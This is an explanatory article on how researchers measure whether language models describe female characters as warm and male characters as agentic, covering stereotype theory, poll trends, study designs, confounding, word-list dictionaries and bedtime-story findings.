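# Warmth and agency in how language models describe male and female characters: measurement and findings

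## Warmth, agency and gender stereotypes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write stories, biographies, reference letters and profiles of imaginary people on request. Researchers drawing on psychology and computer science study whether these models describe women and men differently, and in particular whether they tend to portray women as kind and men as forceful. Two short sketches, invented for illustration, show this kind of difference.

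> Ruth had a gentle word for everyone on the street. She sat with sick neighbours, remembered their children's birthdays and kept the peace at her family's table.

> Daniel was ambitious and hard to discourage. He took over the failing bakery at twenty-six, made the decisions nobody else would make and beat every rival in town.

Both sketches are flattering, both could be true of the same person, and they would read just as well with the names swapped. Ruth's sketch describes what psychologists call communion, meaning concern for others and for relationships. Daniel's describes agency, meaning the pursuit of goals and influence over events. A single pair of sketches reveals almost nothing about the program that wrote it, so researchers examine hundreds or thousands of texts to see whether female characters are described in terms of communion, and male characters in terms of agency, more often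 than chance would produce.

### Two dimensions and their parts

The psychologist David Bakan coined the terms agency and communion in 1966. In *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016) link agency to reaching one's own goals and communion to belonging to a group, two problems that everyone faces repeatedly.

Another pair of terms, warmth and competence, comes from the study of prejudice. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) started from the idea that people meeting someone want to know whether that person means well (warmth) and is able to act on those intentions (competence). The researchers asked students and other adults how American society views various groups (23 in the first full study). Many groups were rated high on one dimension and low on the other. According to their theory, the stereotype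 content model, people pity groups they consider warm but incompetent, such as housewives and elderly people, and envy groups they consider competent but cold, such as feminists and the rich. The model is useful for reading AI-written stories because it explains how a compliment can be part of a low opinion.

Psychologists also divide each dimension into facets. Agency consists of ability (clever, efficient) and assertiveness (ambitious, self-confident), while communion consists of sociability (friendly, caring) and morality (honest, fair). To test this division, Abele and colleagues had 1,808 people in six countries rate themselves on 28 adjectives. Assertiveness and ability correlated at 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Sociability and morality correlated at 0.56, but assertiveness and sociability at only 0.17. The two facets of agency are therefore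 related, but only moderately, with ability accounting for about 30% of the variation in assertiveness. The participants, many of them students, rated only themselves, so the figures are weaker evidence about how readers judge a character in a story.

### Why agency and competence are not synonyms

Researchers disagree about how competence and agency are related. Abele and colleagues treat competence as one half of agency, while Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, treat agency as one half of competence. Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, treat the two as separate categories. The competence scale of Fiske and colleagues consists of five words: competent, intelligent, confident, independent and competitive. Only "competent" and "intelligent" plainly describe ability; the other three are closer to assertiveness.

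| Source | Name for the whole | Name for skill | Name for drive and dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abele and colleagues | agency | competence | assertiveness |
| Fraser and colleagues | competence | ability | agency |
| Fiske and colleagues | competence | no separate name | no separate name |
| Eagly and colleagues | none | competence | agency |

The choice of terms can change what a study finds. Suppose that a model makes its female characters cleverer but less bossy than its male ones. A researcher who counts words such as "brilliant" and "skilled" will report that women lead in competence, while one who counts "bold" and "decisive" will report that men lead in agency. A third who combines the two lists may well find no difference. All three could be right about their own lists. The dictionaries (fixed word lists) that researchers built on these theories have the same problem.

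An overall agency score can also hide a gender difference in human judgements. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019) had 628 people in the United States rate men in general, women in general or themselves on a seven-point scale. Female raters gave men an average of 4.85 for overall agency and women 4.75, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But they rated men higher on assertiveness, at 4.94 against 4.50 for women. This difference disappeared from the overall score partly because they rated women slightly higher on instrumental competence (being effective, productive and so on), at 4.94 against 4.75 for men, though that gap could also be due to chance. Male raters saw a wider gap in assertiveness, with 4.73 for men and 3.99 for women, and likewise no reliable gap in instrumental competence. The participants were a convenience sample from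 an online work platform, so the exact averages may not hold for the country, but an overall score can hide a difference in one of its components whether or not the sample is representative.

In *Navigating the Social World*, Abele, Ellemers and colleagues looked for common ground among five competing psychological models, including the stereotype content model. Among other things, they agreed to merge agency and competence into a single "vertical" dimension. *Ability, Assertiveness, Morality, and Friendliness?* (2025) notes that the five models used such varied questionnaire items between 2002 and 2023 that it is unclear whether the merger fits them.

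Competence may also be harder to spot in writing. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, paid people to rate how 1,633 social media posts portrayed a politician or a social group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the raters reached 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. They may have agreed less on competence because the concept is vague, or because people arguing about politicians online have more to say about honesty than about skill.

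### What people believe about women and men

The best evidence about gender stereotypes comes from opinion polls. Eagly and colleagues pooled 16 nationally representative US polls, conducted between 1946 and 2018, with 30,093 respondents in total. Pollsters asked whether a trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both.

In 1946, 54% of poll respondents who saw a difference in communion between the sexes thought women were more communal. That share rose to 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. Beliefs about agency changed little. Averaged over the polls, 32% of those who saw a difference thought women were more agentic, with no significant trend over seven decades. Beliefs about competence reversed. Among those who saw a difference in intelligence, the share who thought women were more intelligent rose from 34% in 1946 to 65% in 2018.

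These percentages leave out everyone who answered "equal". In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eagly reports that 86% of respondents in 2018 said the sexes were equally intelligent, 9% chose women and 5% chose men. The 65% is therefore a share of only the 14% who chose one sex. On competence as a whole, the share answering "equal" rose from 25% in 1946 to 70% in 2018. Eagly and colleagues found no comparable rise for communion or agency.

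The communion trend is less certain than the competence trend, which held in every check Eagly and colleagues ran. The 1946 poll asked about handling people well, good manners and unselfishness, while the 2018 poll asked about being affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional. Part of the rise from 54% to 97% may come from this change in wording. Pollsters also moved from face-to-face interviews to the telephone and then to online panels, and the communion trend was no longer statistically significant once Eagly and colleagues controlled for polling method. Still, in 2018 nearly everyone who saw any difference believed women were the more communal sex.

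Eagly and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people see women and men do. Women entered paid employment and higher education in large numbers, which raised people's estimates of their competence. But many of them took jobs that require social skill, such as teaching and nursing, and men still hold most positions of authority. If this explanation is right, the modern stereotype concerns who cares for people and who takes charge, and has little to do with ability. A test of AI-written text that measures only ability could therefore miss it.

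### Why one text is not enough

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt (the user's request) and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A temperature near zero makes the top-scoring token almost certain, and a higher one gives the others more of a chance. This random draw is the main reason why the same prompt yields a different story each time. An early draw also affects what follows: once a story has made its heroine a nurse, "gentle"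 becomes a likelier word three sentences later.

Suppose a model calls the main character "kind" in 30% of its stories about women and 20% of its stories about men. If someone generates one story of each sort, the pair will show the true pattern, with only the woman called kind, just 24% of the time. It will show the reverse 14% of the time, and the two stories will match the remaining 62% of the time. With 100 stories of each sort, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is still about 12 points either way, and it takes around 1,000 of each to reduce it to 4. Researchers therefore sample repeatedly. For instance, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, drew ten texts for every request at a temperature of 0.9, for a total of 274,830 texts per model.

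### Difference, stereotype and harm

If a researcher generates enough text and finds more communal words in the stories about women than in those about men, that is a statistical difference between the texts. It is stereotype-consistent if its direction matches what people believe about women and men as groups. Whether the difference causes harm is a separate question, which depends on its effects on people.

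Differences in communion and assertiveness between male and female characters are easy to compare with stereotypes, because the polls are consistent on both traits. For ability, the comparison depends on the year of the poll. A model that gives its male characters more intelligence matches the majority view among Americans who saw a difference in 1946, but contradicts the view of nearly everyone asked in 2018. Deas and McKeown distinguish an impression, which is a judgement about one person, from a stereotype, which is a generalisation about people because of the group they belong to. Evidence of a stereotype therefore has to come from a pattern across many characters, not from a single warm heroine.

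Whether describing women as warm harms them is contested, since the description is not an insult. Fraser and colleagues give the usual objection to flattering stereotypes, which is that they dictate roles people are then expected to fill, whether or not they can or want to. They add that stereotypes can deny a group an equal place in society, distribute benefits and burdens unfairly, and distress people who come to believe them about themselves. Fiske and colleagues go further, arguing that praise for a group's warmth helps keep the group subordinate, because it rewards deference while the accompanying low opinion of the group's competence justifies its position. In Northwestern University's announcement of the poll study, Eagly says that most leadership roles call for more agency than communion, so people who credit women with less ambition and decisiveness put them at a disadvantage.

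In the same announcement, however, Eagly counts women's greater communion as an advantage, since jobs increasingly reward social skills. Warmth also need not lower perceived ability. In the ratings that Hentschel and colleagues collected, concern for others correlated at 0.63 with instrumental competence, so raters mostly considered kind people capable as well. The descriptions may also reflect a real difference. Women in that study rated themselves higher on communion than men rated themselves (5.31 against 4.91), although stereotypes can influence self-ratings too.

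These replies seem to be strong answers to a complaint about warmth itself, but they are much weaker when a text gives women communion *instead of* assertiveness. The correlation between concern for others and assertiveness in the same data was only 0.13. Ruth's sketch contains no ambition or success, and a critic can reasonably object to that omission, above all in a reference letter, where an employer may act on it. Daniel's sketch has an omission too, since it mentions no friends. Removing the kindness from Ruth's sketch would be a poor remedy. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the cold-hearted career woman, offered as the opposite of the nurturing housewife, may be an equally harmful picture.

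## Prompts, comparisons and which gender the model picks

To compare how a model describes women and men, a researcher can either state each character's gender in the prompt or let the model pick it. The two designs are suited to different questions.

### Where gender enters a request

A user can mention gender in several parts of a request, as in these invented examples.

| Who carries the gender | Example | What a difference between a female and a male version would concern |
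|---|---|---|
| Character | "Write a story about a female pilot." | How the model describes women and men |
| Recipient | "Write a bedtime story for my son." | What the model offers to girls and boys |
| Narrator | "I am a grandmother. Write a story for me to tell." | Whether the storyteller's gender changes the story |
| Adopted persona | "You are a young woman. Describe your day." | How the model imitates women and men |
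| Name alone | "Write a reference letter for Emily Clark." | What the model infers from a name |

A prompt can specify the gender of the character, the story's recipient or the persona the model adopts, and these are easy to mix up. If stories for daughters contain more communal words than stories for sons, their heroines are not necessarily warmer, because a story for a daughter may star a boy or a dragon. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), who varied the recipient and the narrator of bedtime stories in *Once Upon a Bias*, give much the same warning. A model told to write as a woman may be imitating how women write, so its words are evidence about style as well as character. "Emily" and "Harold" differ in likely age as well as gender, and many names suggest an ethnicity or a social class, so a researcher who relies on names needs a lot of them.

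All these requests supply a gender, or at least a strong hint of one, and researchers call this prompted gender. Gender is unprompted when the request leaves it open, as in *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025). For example, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) asked for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a particular occupation, and the model had to pick the child's gender. Prompted gender suits the study of description because the researcher can hold everything else constant, but it can't show how often women appear, because the researcher has already set the gender. Unprompted texts show both who appears and how the model describes them, but the two are hard to separate.

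Prompts also differ in how much the model has to invent. When a user asks for a reference letter and gives only a name and a job title, the model has to make up the candidate's achievements, and it may give a man a promotion and a woman a reputation for kindness. If the user pastes in a biography, differences come mostly from which facts the model selects and how it phrases them. Providing a biography is closer to how someone would sensibly use a chatbot to write a letter, but it probably makes gender differences harder to find.

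Real biographies of women and men differ before any model reads them, which makes comparisons harder. Researchers can deal with this by using each biography twice and changing only words such as "he" and "she". *Bias in Bios* (2019) did this with programs that guess a person's occupation from a biography. One program recognised some female rappers as rappers only when their biographies used male words. With the original female words, it had labelled 14.7% of that group as models. The same swap works when the task is writing a letter instead of guessing an occupation.

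### When the job explains the difference

Suppose a researcher asks a model for 500 stories about a nurse and 500 about a mechanic, all of equal length, without specifying the character's gender. The model makes 90% of the nurses female and 90% of the mechanics male. It also uses more warmth words in the nurse stories, whatever the nurse's gender.

| Story about | Female characters | Male characters | Warmth words per 1,000 tokens |
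|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | 450 | 50 | 12 |
| A mechanic | 50 | 450 | 4 |

The average rates are then

women: (450 × 12 + 50 × 4) / 500 = 11.2

men: (50 × 12 + 450 × 4) / 500 = 4.8.

The model appears to use more than twice as many warmth words for women as for men, although it describes a female nurse exactly as it describes a male one. This is confounding, because occupation is related both to the character's gender and to the words in the story, and so produces a link between the two.

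A matched comparison removes the problem. The researcher asks for 250 stories each about a female nurse, a male nurse, a female mechanic and a male mechanic, using otherwise identical prompts. Women and men now have the same mix of jobs, and both average 8 warmth words per 1,000 tokens. If female nurses had averaged 13 and male nurses 11 over enough stories, the researcher could have attributed the gap to the stated gender, because the job was the same.

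The original gap of 11.2 against 4.8 still exists in the stories. A child who read all thousand would meet mostly warm women and brisk men, and might well learn something from which jobs each gender holds. Matching by occupation deliberately removes that difference in jobs, so a matched comparison can show no gap even when nearly every nurse is a woman. Whether to control for occupation depends on whether the researcher wants to study how the model describes men and women in the same job or what readers encounter across all the stories.

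Models often write too few characters of one gender for matching afterwards, such as comparing only the female and male nurses in their stories. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write about a day in the life of people in 66 professions, around 30 times each. Half were professions that people associate with women, and all but five of those produced only female characters, which left no men to compare them with, even with statistical adjustment.

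Stating the gender also has a drawback. "Male nurse" is a marked phrase in English, and a model may respond with a story about a man who wins over doubtful patients, which it would not have written if asked for a story about a nurse whom it then named David. Developers may also have trained models to take care when a request mentions gender. A matched comparison measures the effect of stating a gender, which may differ from the effect of a gender the model chose itself.

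### Who appears when the request leaves gender open

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, for stories about people in various occupations, and 82% of the main characters were male. When they made the same request of ten newer models, collecting 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations, women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only 5.

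Chen and colleagues suspect that developers caused the change through later rounds of training, which use human examples and ratings to steer a model towards answers people prefer. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, and these differences could explain some or all of the change.

The models produced more women overall, but their ranking of occupations from most to least male still roughly matched the usual one. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs by their share of male characters and compared the result with two other rankings, one based on how male or female people in a 2003 study considered each job, the other on US employment figures. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to people's beliefs (0.46 to 0.74) than to the actual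 workforce (0.34 to 0.66), though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54). A model can add women to every job without changing the ranking. For example, if people think 10% of nurses, 60% of lawyers and 90% of carpenters are men, a model that makes them 0%, 15% and 70% male keeps the same order.

Language models rarely make talking animals female in the stories they write. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and asked for up to three more sentences. Across seven animals and 23,800 stories, the models used feminine pronouns for the animal in 2.2% of stories and masculine pronouns in 40.6%. In almost all the rest, they used "it" or avoided pronouns. The masculine share ranged from 11.5% for OLMo 3, an open model, to 65.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but no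 model used feminine pronouns in more than 3.8% of its stories.

People also tend to imagine animals as male, though less than the models do. In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of the data-journalism site The Pudding completed nearly the same story, making 13.4% of the animals female and 39.8% male. The readers saw only the river version, and in the models' river stories the feminine share was 2.8%, about a fifth of the human figure. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests in a University of Washington announcement (2026) that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias, although outsiders can test this only from the models' output. If Walsh is right, the approach has worked badly, because it has removed most of the "she" stories and left the "he" stories in place.

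Scripts that models write for films, podcasts and videos also lean male. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, studied 22 roles, from engineer to shopping for groceries. They surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs each role, then tested eight models. When asked the survey question directly, general-purpose models gave answers equivalent to 44% male on average, broadly in line with the respondents' answers. When the same models wrote scripts about an unspecified person in the role, the figure rose to 66%. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. The percentages are converted from a five-point answer scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

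Most of that male surplus came from languages other than English. Scripts written from Hindi requests scored 84% male, from Yoruba 72% and from Swahili 62%, compared with 51% from English and 50% from Hausa. Grammar may play some part. The Hindi word for "person" is grammatically masculine, and the verb in the sample Hindi request agrees with it, so the request is not quite neutral. The sample Hausa request asks for several Nigerians, which could push the score towards 50%, since Kazemi and colleagues counted scripts without a single gendered protagonist as halfway between male and female. But Yoruba and Swahili pronouns do not mark gender, so grammar is at best a partial explanation.

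### Why the counts disagree

Differences in the requests must account for much of the apparent contradiction between these results, because Chen and Finkley both tested the same model, GPT-4o. It wrote mostly about women when the request named a human occupation, but it made 40.2% of its talking animals masculine and 2.8% feminine.

One relevant feature of a prompt is whether it lets the model avoid choosing a gender. Chen and colleagues asked for the main character's full name and inferred gender from it, so nearly every story counted as male or female. In a three-sentence story about a bear, the model can write "the bear" throughout and never give it a gender. The topic probably matters as well. Critics have complained for years about male doctors and female nurses in AI-written text, which gives developers a reason to correct stories about jobs, but few people have complained about the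 gender of animal characters.

The list of jobs makes a surprisingly large difference because models tend to settle on one gender for each occupation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models produce over 1.5 million profiles of imaginary American workers in 41 occupations, usually 10,000 per occupation from each model. Real occupations are nearly all mixed, but the typical occupation was 100% one gender for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Google's Gemini. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* describes a similar "winner-takes-all" pattern for religion and caste in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about India.

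The gender a model gives most characters in an occupation is not always the majority gender in the real job. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, it was the minority gender, and in 20 of those 27 that gender was female. Women hold 23% of American chefs' jobs, yet all four models made most chefs female. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, against 15% in reality. But the models made truck drivers, electricians and construction workers even more male than they are in reality. Spillner had found the same split in GPT-3.5, which wrote about female doctors, lawyers and astronauts but male carpenters and butchers.

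With such a model, the overall share of women depends heavily on which jobs a researcher includes. If the model made every professional a woman and every tradesperson a man, a list of ten professions and five trades would give 67% women, while five professions and ten trades would give 33%. Even within one dataset, the direction of the overall result can depend on the analysis. Van der Linden and colleagues found women slightly too common on average over the 41 occupations, but a statistical model that pooled the four systems put the share of women 6 percentage points too low in an occupation with a typical share of women. When they analysed the systems separately, three of the four had too high a share of women in such an occupation. The shares for particular jobs are much more reliable than any single figure for overall gender balance.

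Language accounts for part of the remaining conflict. Kazemi and colleagues' English scripts were close to balanced, so they disagree less with Chen and colleagues in English than the 66% figure suggests. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the roles, nationalities and languages in their requests, and to the fact that one study used names while the other used different clues. Nobody has varied all of these in a single experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown.

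Equal numbers of male and female characters would not show that a model describes them alike. Mickel and colleagues found that women outnumbered men across occupations in generated personas and biographies, but the models still described women and men differently.

### From trait to gender

In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) gave models traits, such as caring or assertiveness, and measured the gender of the resulting story, whereas the usual design fixes the gender and looks for traits. They collected 148,082 short stories, in words a three-year-old would understand, from two OpenAI models and three versions of DeepSeek-R1. Each request contained zero, one, two or six traits.

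To measure gender, they counted words from a list of 14,255 gendered names, pronouns and nouns, and computed

gap = (male words − female words) / (male words + female words).

A gap of zero means a story has as many male words as female ones, and a story with seven male words and three female ones has a gap of 0.4. Averaged over the five models, the gap was 0.33 with no trait, 0.22 with one, 0.16 with two and 0.21 with six. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that including a trait reduces the male surplus, whichever gender the trait is associated with.

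That conclusion is shaky because the requests with traits ask for a story "about humans" and the request without a trait does not. Without that phrase, the model may well write a toddler a story about a bear, and Finkley and colleagues' results suggest which pronoun it would use for the bear. The difference in wording could account for some or all of the drop from 0.33 to 0.22.

Comparing one trait with another avoids this, since all those requests share the same wording. Masoudian and colleagues used the psychological literature to classify 12 attributes as stereotypically female and 12 as stereotypically male. With a single female-typed attribute, GPT-4o's gap moved 0.21 towards women from its starting point, and with a male-typed one it moved 0.10 towards men. The smallest DeepSeek model hardly distinguished between the two types, but human raters also doubted that its stories expressed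 the requested traits. Two attributes of the same type had a stronger effect than one, while a female-typed and a male-typed attribute together roughly cancelled out. The exact sizes may be unreliable, because GPT-4o's overall gap fell by 0.15 with one attribute, which is hard to reconcile with shifts of 0.21 and 0.10 in opposite directions.

Masoudian and colleagues also found that a story's gap moved in the direction the literature predicts 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4o reached 64.7%, while the smallest DeepSeek model was roughly at chance, at 51.3%. The average gap was in the expected direction for 19 of the 24 attributes.

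The result of 19 out of 24 attributes is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model ignores traits and writes seven all-male stories for every three all-female ones. Its average gap is 0.4, and 70% of its stories lie above that average. This method would then count every male-typed trait as agreeing with psychology 70% of the time and every female-typed trait 30% of the time. This problem mostly doesn't affect the overall figure of 60.1%, because there are equal numbers of male-typed and female-typed traits and the errors offset each other. It still affects the count of attributes, since 11 of the 19 successes are male-typed.

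Stories about caring moved towards women 69% of the time despite the general male tilt, which makes the result stronger than it looks. Assertiveness was the only male-typed attribute that did not shift stories in the expected direction. Only 44% of stories about it moved towards men, and for GPT-4o only 31% did, even though assertiveness is the facet of agency on which people distinguish the sexes most clearly. Perhaps a story about assertiveness for small children tends to be about a girl who learns to speak up.

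The male-typed attributes that did move stories towards men were often unpleasant, such as aggressive, manipulative and tyrannical. The highest average agreement, 76%, was for "bad ending", which is not a trait. Masoudian and colleagues assigned it to men on the theory that people associate women with good things. When all the attributes in a request were positive, even male-typed ones tended to move the story towards women. Negativity does not explain the whole pattern, since negative female-typed attributes such as gossiping still moved stories towards women. But the study offers little evidence of an association between men and admirable kinds of agency.

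The method also doesn't identify which character has the trait. It counts gendered words in the whole story, regardless of which character they refer to. A story in which a mother nurses her sick son Tom, and Tom then talks about his day, may contain more male words than female ones, although the caring person is a woman. The results show that the word "caring" in a request changes the gender balance of the story, but not that the model made its women caring.

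Nor do they show how often the model would make a woman caring if left to itself. The two directions are related by Bayes' rule:

P(caring | woman) / P(caring | man) = [P(woman | caring) / P(man | caring)] × [P(man) / P(woman)].

Suppose a model's characters include twice as many men as women, and its caring characters are half women and half men. The right-hand side is then 1 × 2, so a female character is twice as likely as a male one to be caring. Masoudian and colleagues were therefore right to measure changes from a starting point. But the rule applies to caring characters that the model produced unprompted, and in their experiment the researchers supplied the trait. A model could associate caring with women when a prompt asks for a caring character, but rarely describe characters as caring otherwise.

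## Counting warmth and agency words

The simplest way to measure how a model describes people is to count words. A researcher takes a list of words for a quality such as agency and counts how often they appear in each group of texts. Software can do this for any number of texts, and two researchers with the same list and the same rules will get the same answer. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) used a word list to look for competence in over 57 million responses to pictures of people, too many for a team of readers. But the quality of the results depends on the list, and the three main lists differ a good deal.

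### How researchers built the lists

In *The big two dictionaries*, Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) made one word list for agency and one for communion. They followed the approach behind Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program psychologists often use to sort words into categories. According to *The Big Two*, an unsigned set of slides about the paper, six to eight trained judges proposed words, checked the lists' statistical properties and then decided which words to keep. The final lists had 192 entries for agency and 184 for communion. *Dictionary methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives "want" and "achieve" as examples from an agency list and "love" and "friend" from a communion list.

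Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues tested the lists by counting words in job advertisements. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs contained more agentic than communal words, and those for female-dominated jobs showed the reverse. According to the slides, the agency list overlapped most with LIWC's achievement and reward lists and did not show the association with the power list that the researchers had expected. It therefore probably captures striving for a goal better than dominance over other people. Both lists cover only the high end of their dimension, so a story full of cold or timid people gets few matches.

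*Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (2021), by Nicolas, Bai and Susan Fiske, who co-developed the stereotype content model, describes word lists with broader coverage. They started with 341 words from the psychological literature and asked 201 people to write down what came to mind about groups such as elderly or wealthy people. The 341 words covered only 20% of the answers. The list included "thief", for instance, but not "robber". They then used WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms and antonyms, to expand the list to 14,449 words in 28 categories, which covered 84% of the answers in a second survey.

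Four of the 28 categories are the facets of agency and communion: ability, assertiveness, sociability and morality. Each has a high end and a low end, but a high word is not necessarily positive. "Aggressive" is a high-assertiveness word, although most people consider it an insult. The morality list has 477 high words and 1,865 low ones, perhaps because English has so many words for wrongdoing. Automatic expansion also added some strange entries, such as "setup", which is on the morality list because it can mean framing someone for a crime, although it means something else in most texts.

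In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) objects to automatic expansion because near-synonyms such as "skinny" and "slender" can have very different associations. He therefore paid people to rate about 26,000 words, one at a time, on trust and on sociability. Both scales run from −3 to 3, and a word typically received eight or more ratings on each. Scores from random halves of the ratings correlated at about 0.94 or higher, so the averages are very stable. A word's warmth score is whichever of its two scores is further from zero. For example, "uplifting", with 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, gets 3, and "birdbrain", with −1.71 and −2.62, gets −2.62.

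Under that rule, a word rated 2.0 for sociability but −2.1 for trust would count as cold, and its warmth score would not reflect its sociability. Raters also judged many inanimate objects to be moderately unsociable, which helps explain why 47.5% of the words lean cold and only 42% lean warm. A story about rocks and engines could therefore score as cold even if none of its characters are unfriendly. Mohammad also publishes separate trust and sociability scores, which are probably safer for fiction.

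| | Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues | Nicolas and Bai | Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Trained judges | Psychology papers, expanded with WordNet | An existing word list, rated by paid volunteers |
| Size | 376 entries | 14,449 words in 28 categories | About 26,000 words |
| Facets | None | Sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness | Trust, sociability |
| Low end | No | Yes | Yes |
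| Value of a word | Match or no match | High or low | −3 to 3 |

According to Ayesh and colleagues, Mohammad's list now contains over 42,000 words and phrases. Its competence scores come from an earlier list in which people rated words for dominance, so the old disagreement about what competence means applies here too.

Word counts from these lists partly match human ratings. Nicolas and Bai had two people rate the subjects of 500 newspaper obituaries and compared the ratings with word counts. The correlations were 0.39 for ability, 0.34 for sociability, 0.29 for assertiveness and 0.26 for morality. These are low, but the two raters often disagreed, and obituaries are nearly all complimentary, which leaves little variation to detect. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024), in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, tried the same lists on adjectives that people had chosen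 for ten occupations. Counting words mostly matched the same people's ratings less closely than comparing sentence meanings did, but it did better for assertiveness.

### From a story to a rate

The sketches of Ruth and Daniel that opened the first section illustrate the counting. Suppose the communion list consists of "gentle", "peace", "care\*" and "famil\*", and the agency list of "beat", "lead\*", "ambitio\*" and "deci\*". An asterisk marks a stem, which matches any word that begins with those letters. Ruth's 27-word sketch contains three communion matches ("gentle", "peace" and "family's") and no agency matches. Daniel's 28-word sketch contains three agency matches ("ambitious", "decisions" and "beat") and no communion matches.

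The count gets the contrast right but misses a lot. Ruth's kindest act is sitting with sick neighbours, and none of those words is on the list. A list of low-ability words might well include "failing", but here it describes the bakery Daniel took over and rescued. Stems also cause errors, since "care\*" matches "career" and "careless".

Negation needs a special rule, because a plain count treats "never gentle" as a sign of gentleness. In their study of bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues used the grammar of the sentence and a window of three tokens to find negated words. They discarded those matches rather than counting them towards the opposite category, so "not kind" counts as neither kindness nor unkindness. A window like this can also discard words that aren't negated. In "she was not afraid to lead", the word "lead" falls within three tokens of "not", but the sentence describes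 her as willing to lead.

Longer texts contain more matches of every sort, so researchers divide by length:

rate = 1,000 × matches / tokens.

Ruth's sketch has a communion rate of 3 / 27 × 1,000, or about 111, which is absurdly high because the sketch is so short and so single-minded. Real stories score far lower. To compare two groups, the researcher adds up the matches and the tokens for each group, calculates the two rates and takes the logarithm of their ratio:

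*G* = ln(rate for sons / rate for daughters).

If the rates are equal, *G* is zero. The logarithm gives a doubling (0.69) and a halving (−0.69) the same magnitude, whereas the plain ratios of 2 and 0.5 lie at unequal distances from 1. Small values can be read as approximate percentage differences, so a *G* of 0.08 means a rate roughly 8% higher.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues asked 16 models for bedtime stories in English of 100 to 200 words. In each request, the user is a narrator, such as a grandmother or an uncle, whose family comes from a particular country and who is telling a story to a daughter or a son. The requests differ only in the narrator, the child's gender and the country. The researchers used 12 narrators and 35 countries, and ran each combination of model, narrator and country five times for a daughter and five times for a son, for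 a total of 67,200 requests.

They dropped 4,327 results, mostly failures, refusals and texts of under 20 words, and kept 62,873 stories. The comparison required at least one story for each child in a combination, which left 62,711 stories in 6,367 combinations. They left Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, out of the comparison between models because it produced so few usable stories. The other models include GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and many smaller models that anyone can download. All date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

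The agency and communion counts use the word lists of Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues, and the facet counts use those of Nicolas and Bai. Two short lists from an older test cover career and family.

| Category | Rate for daughters | Rate for sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
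| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The log-rate ratios for the first two rows are

agency: ln(34.88 / 32.14) = 0.082

communion: ln(46.00 / 49.33) = −0.070.

Stories for sons contain more agency words and fewer communion words than stories for daughters, which matches the stereotype. Muthukumarana and colleagues combine the two results in a score they call recipient stereotype alignment. It is the log-rate ratio for agency minus the one for communion, 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152. Since exp(0.152) is about 1.16, the ratio of agency words to communion words is about 16% higher in stories for sons. Stories for daughters contain about 65 agency words for every 100 communion words, and stories for sons contain about 76.

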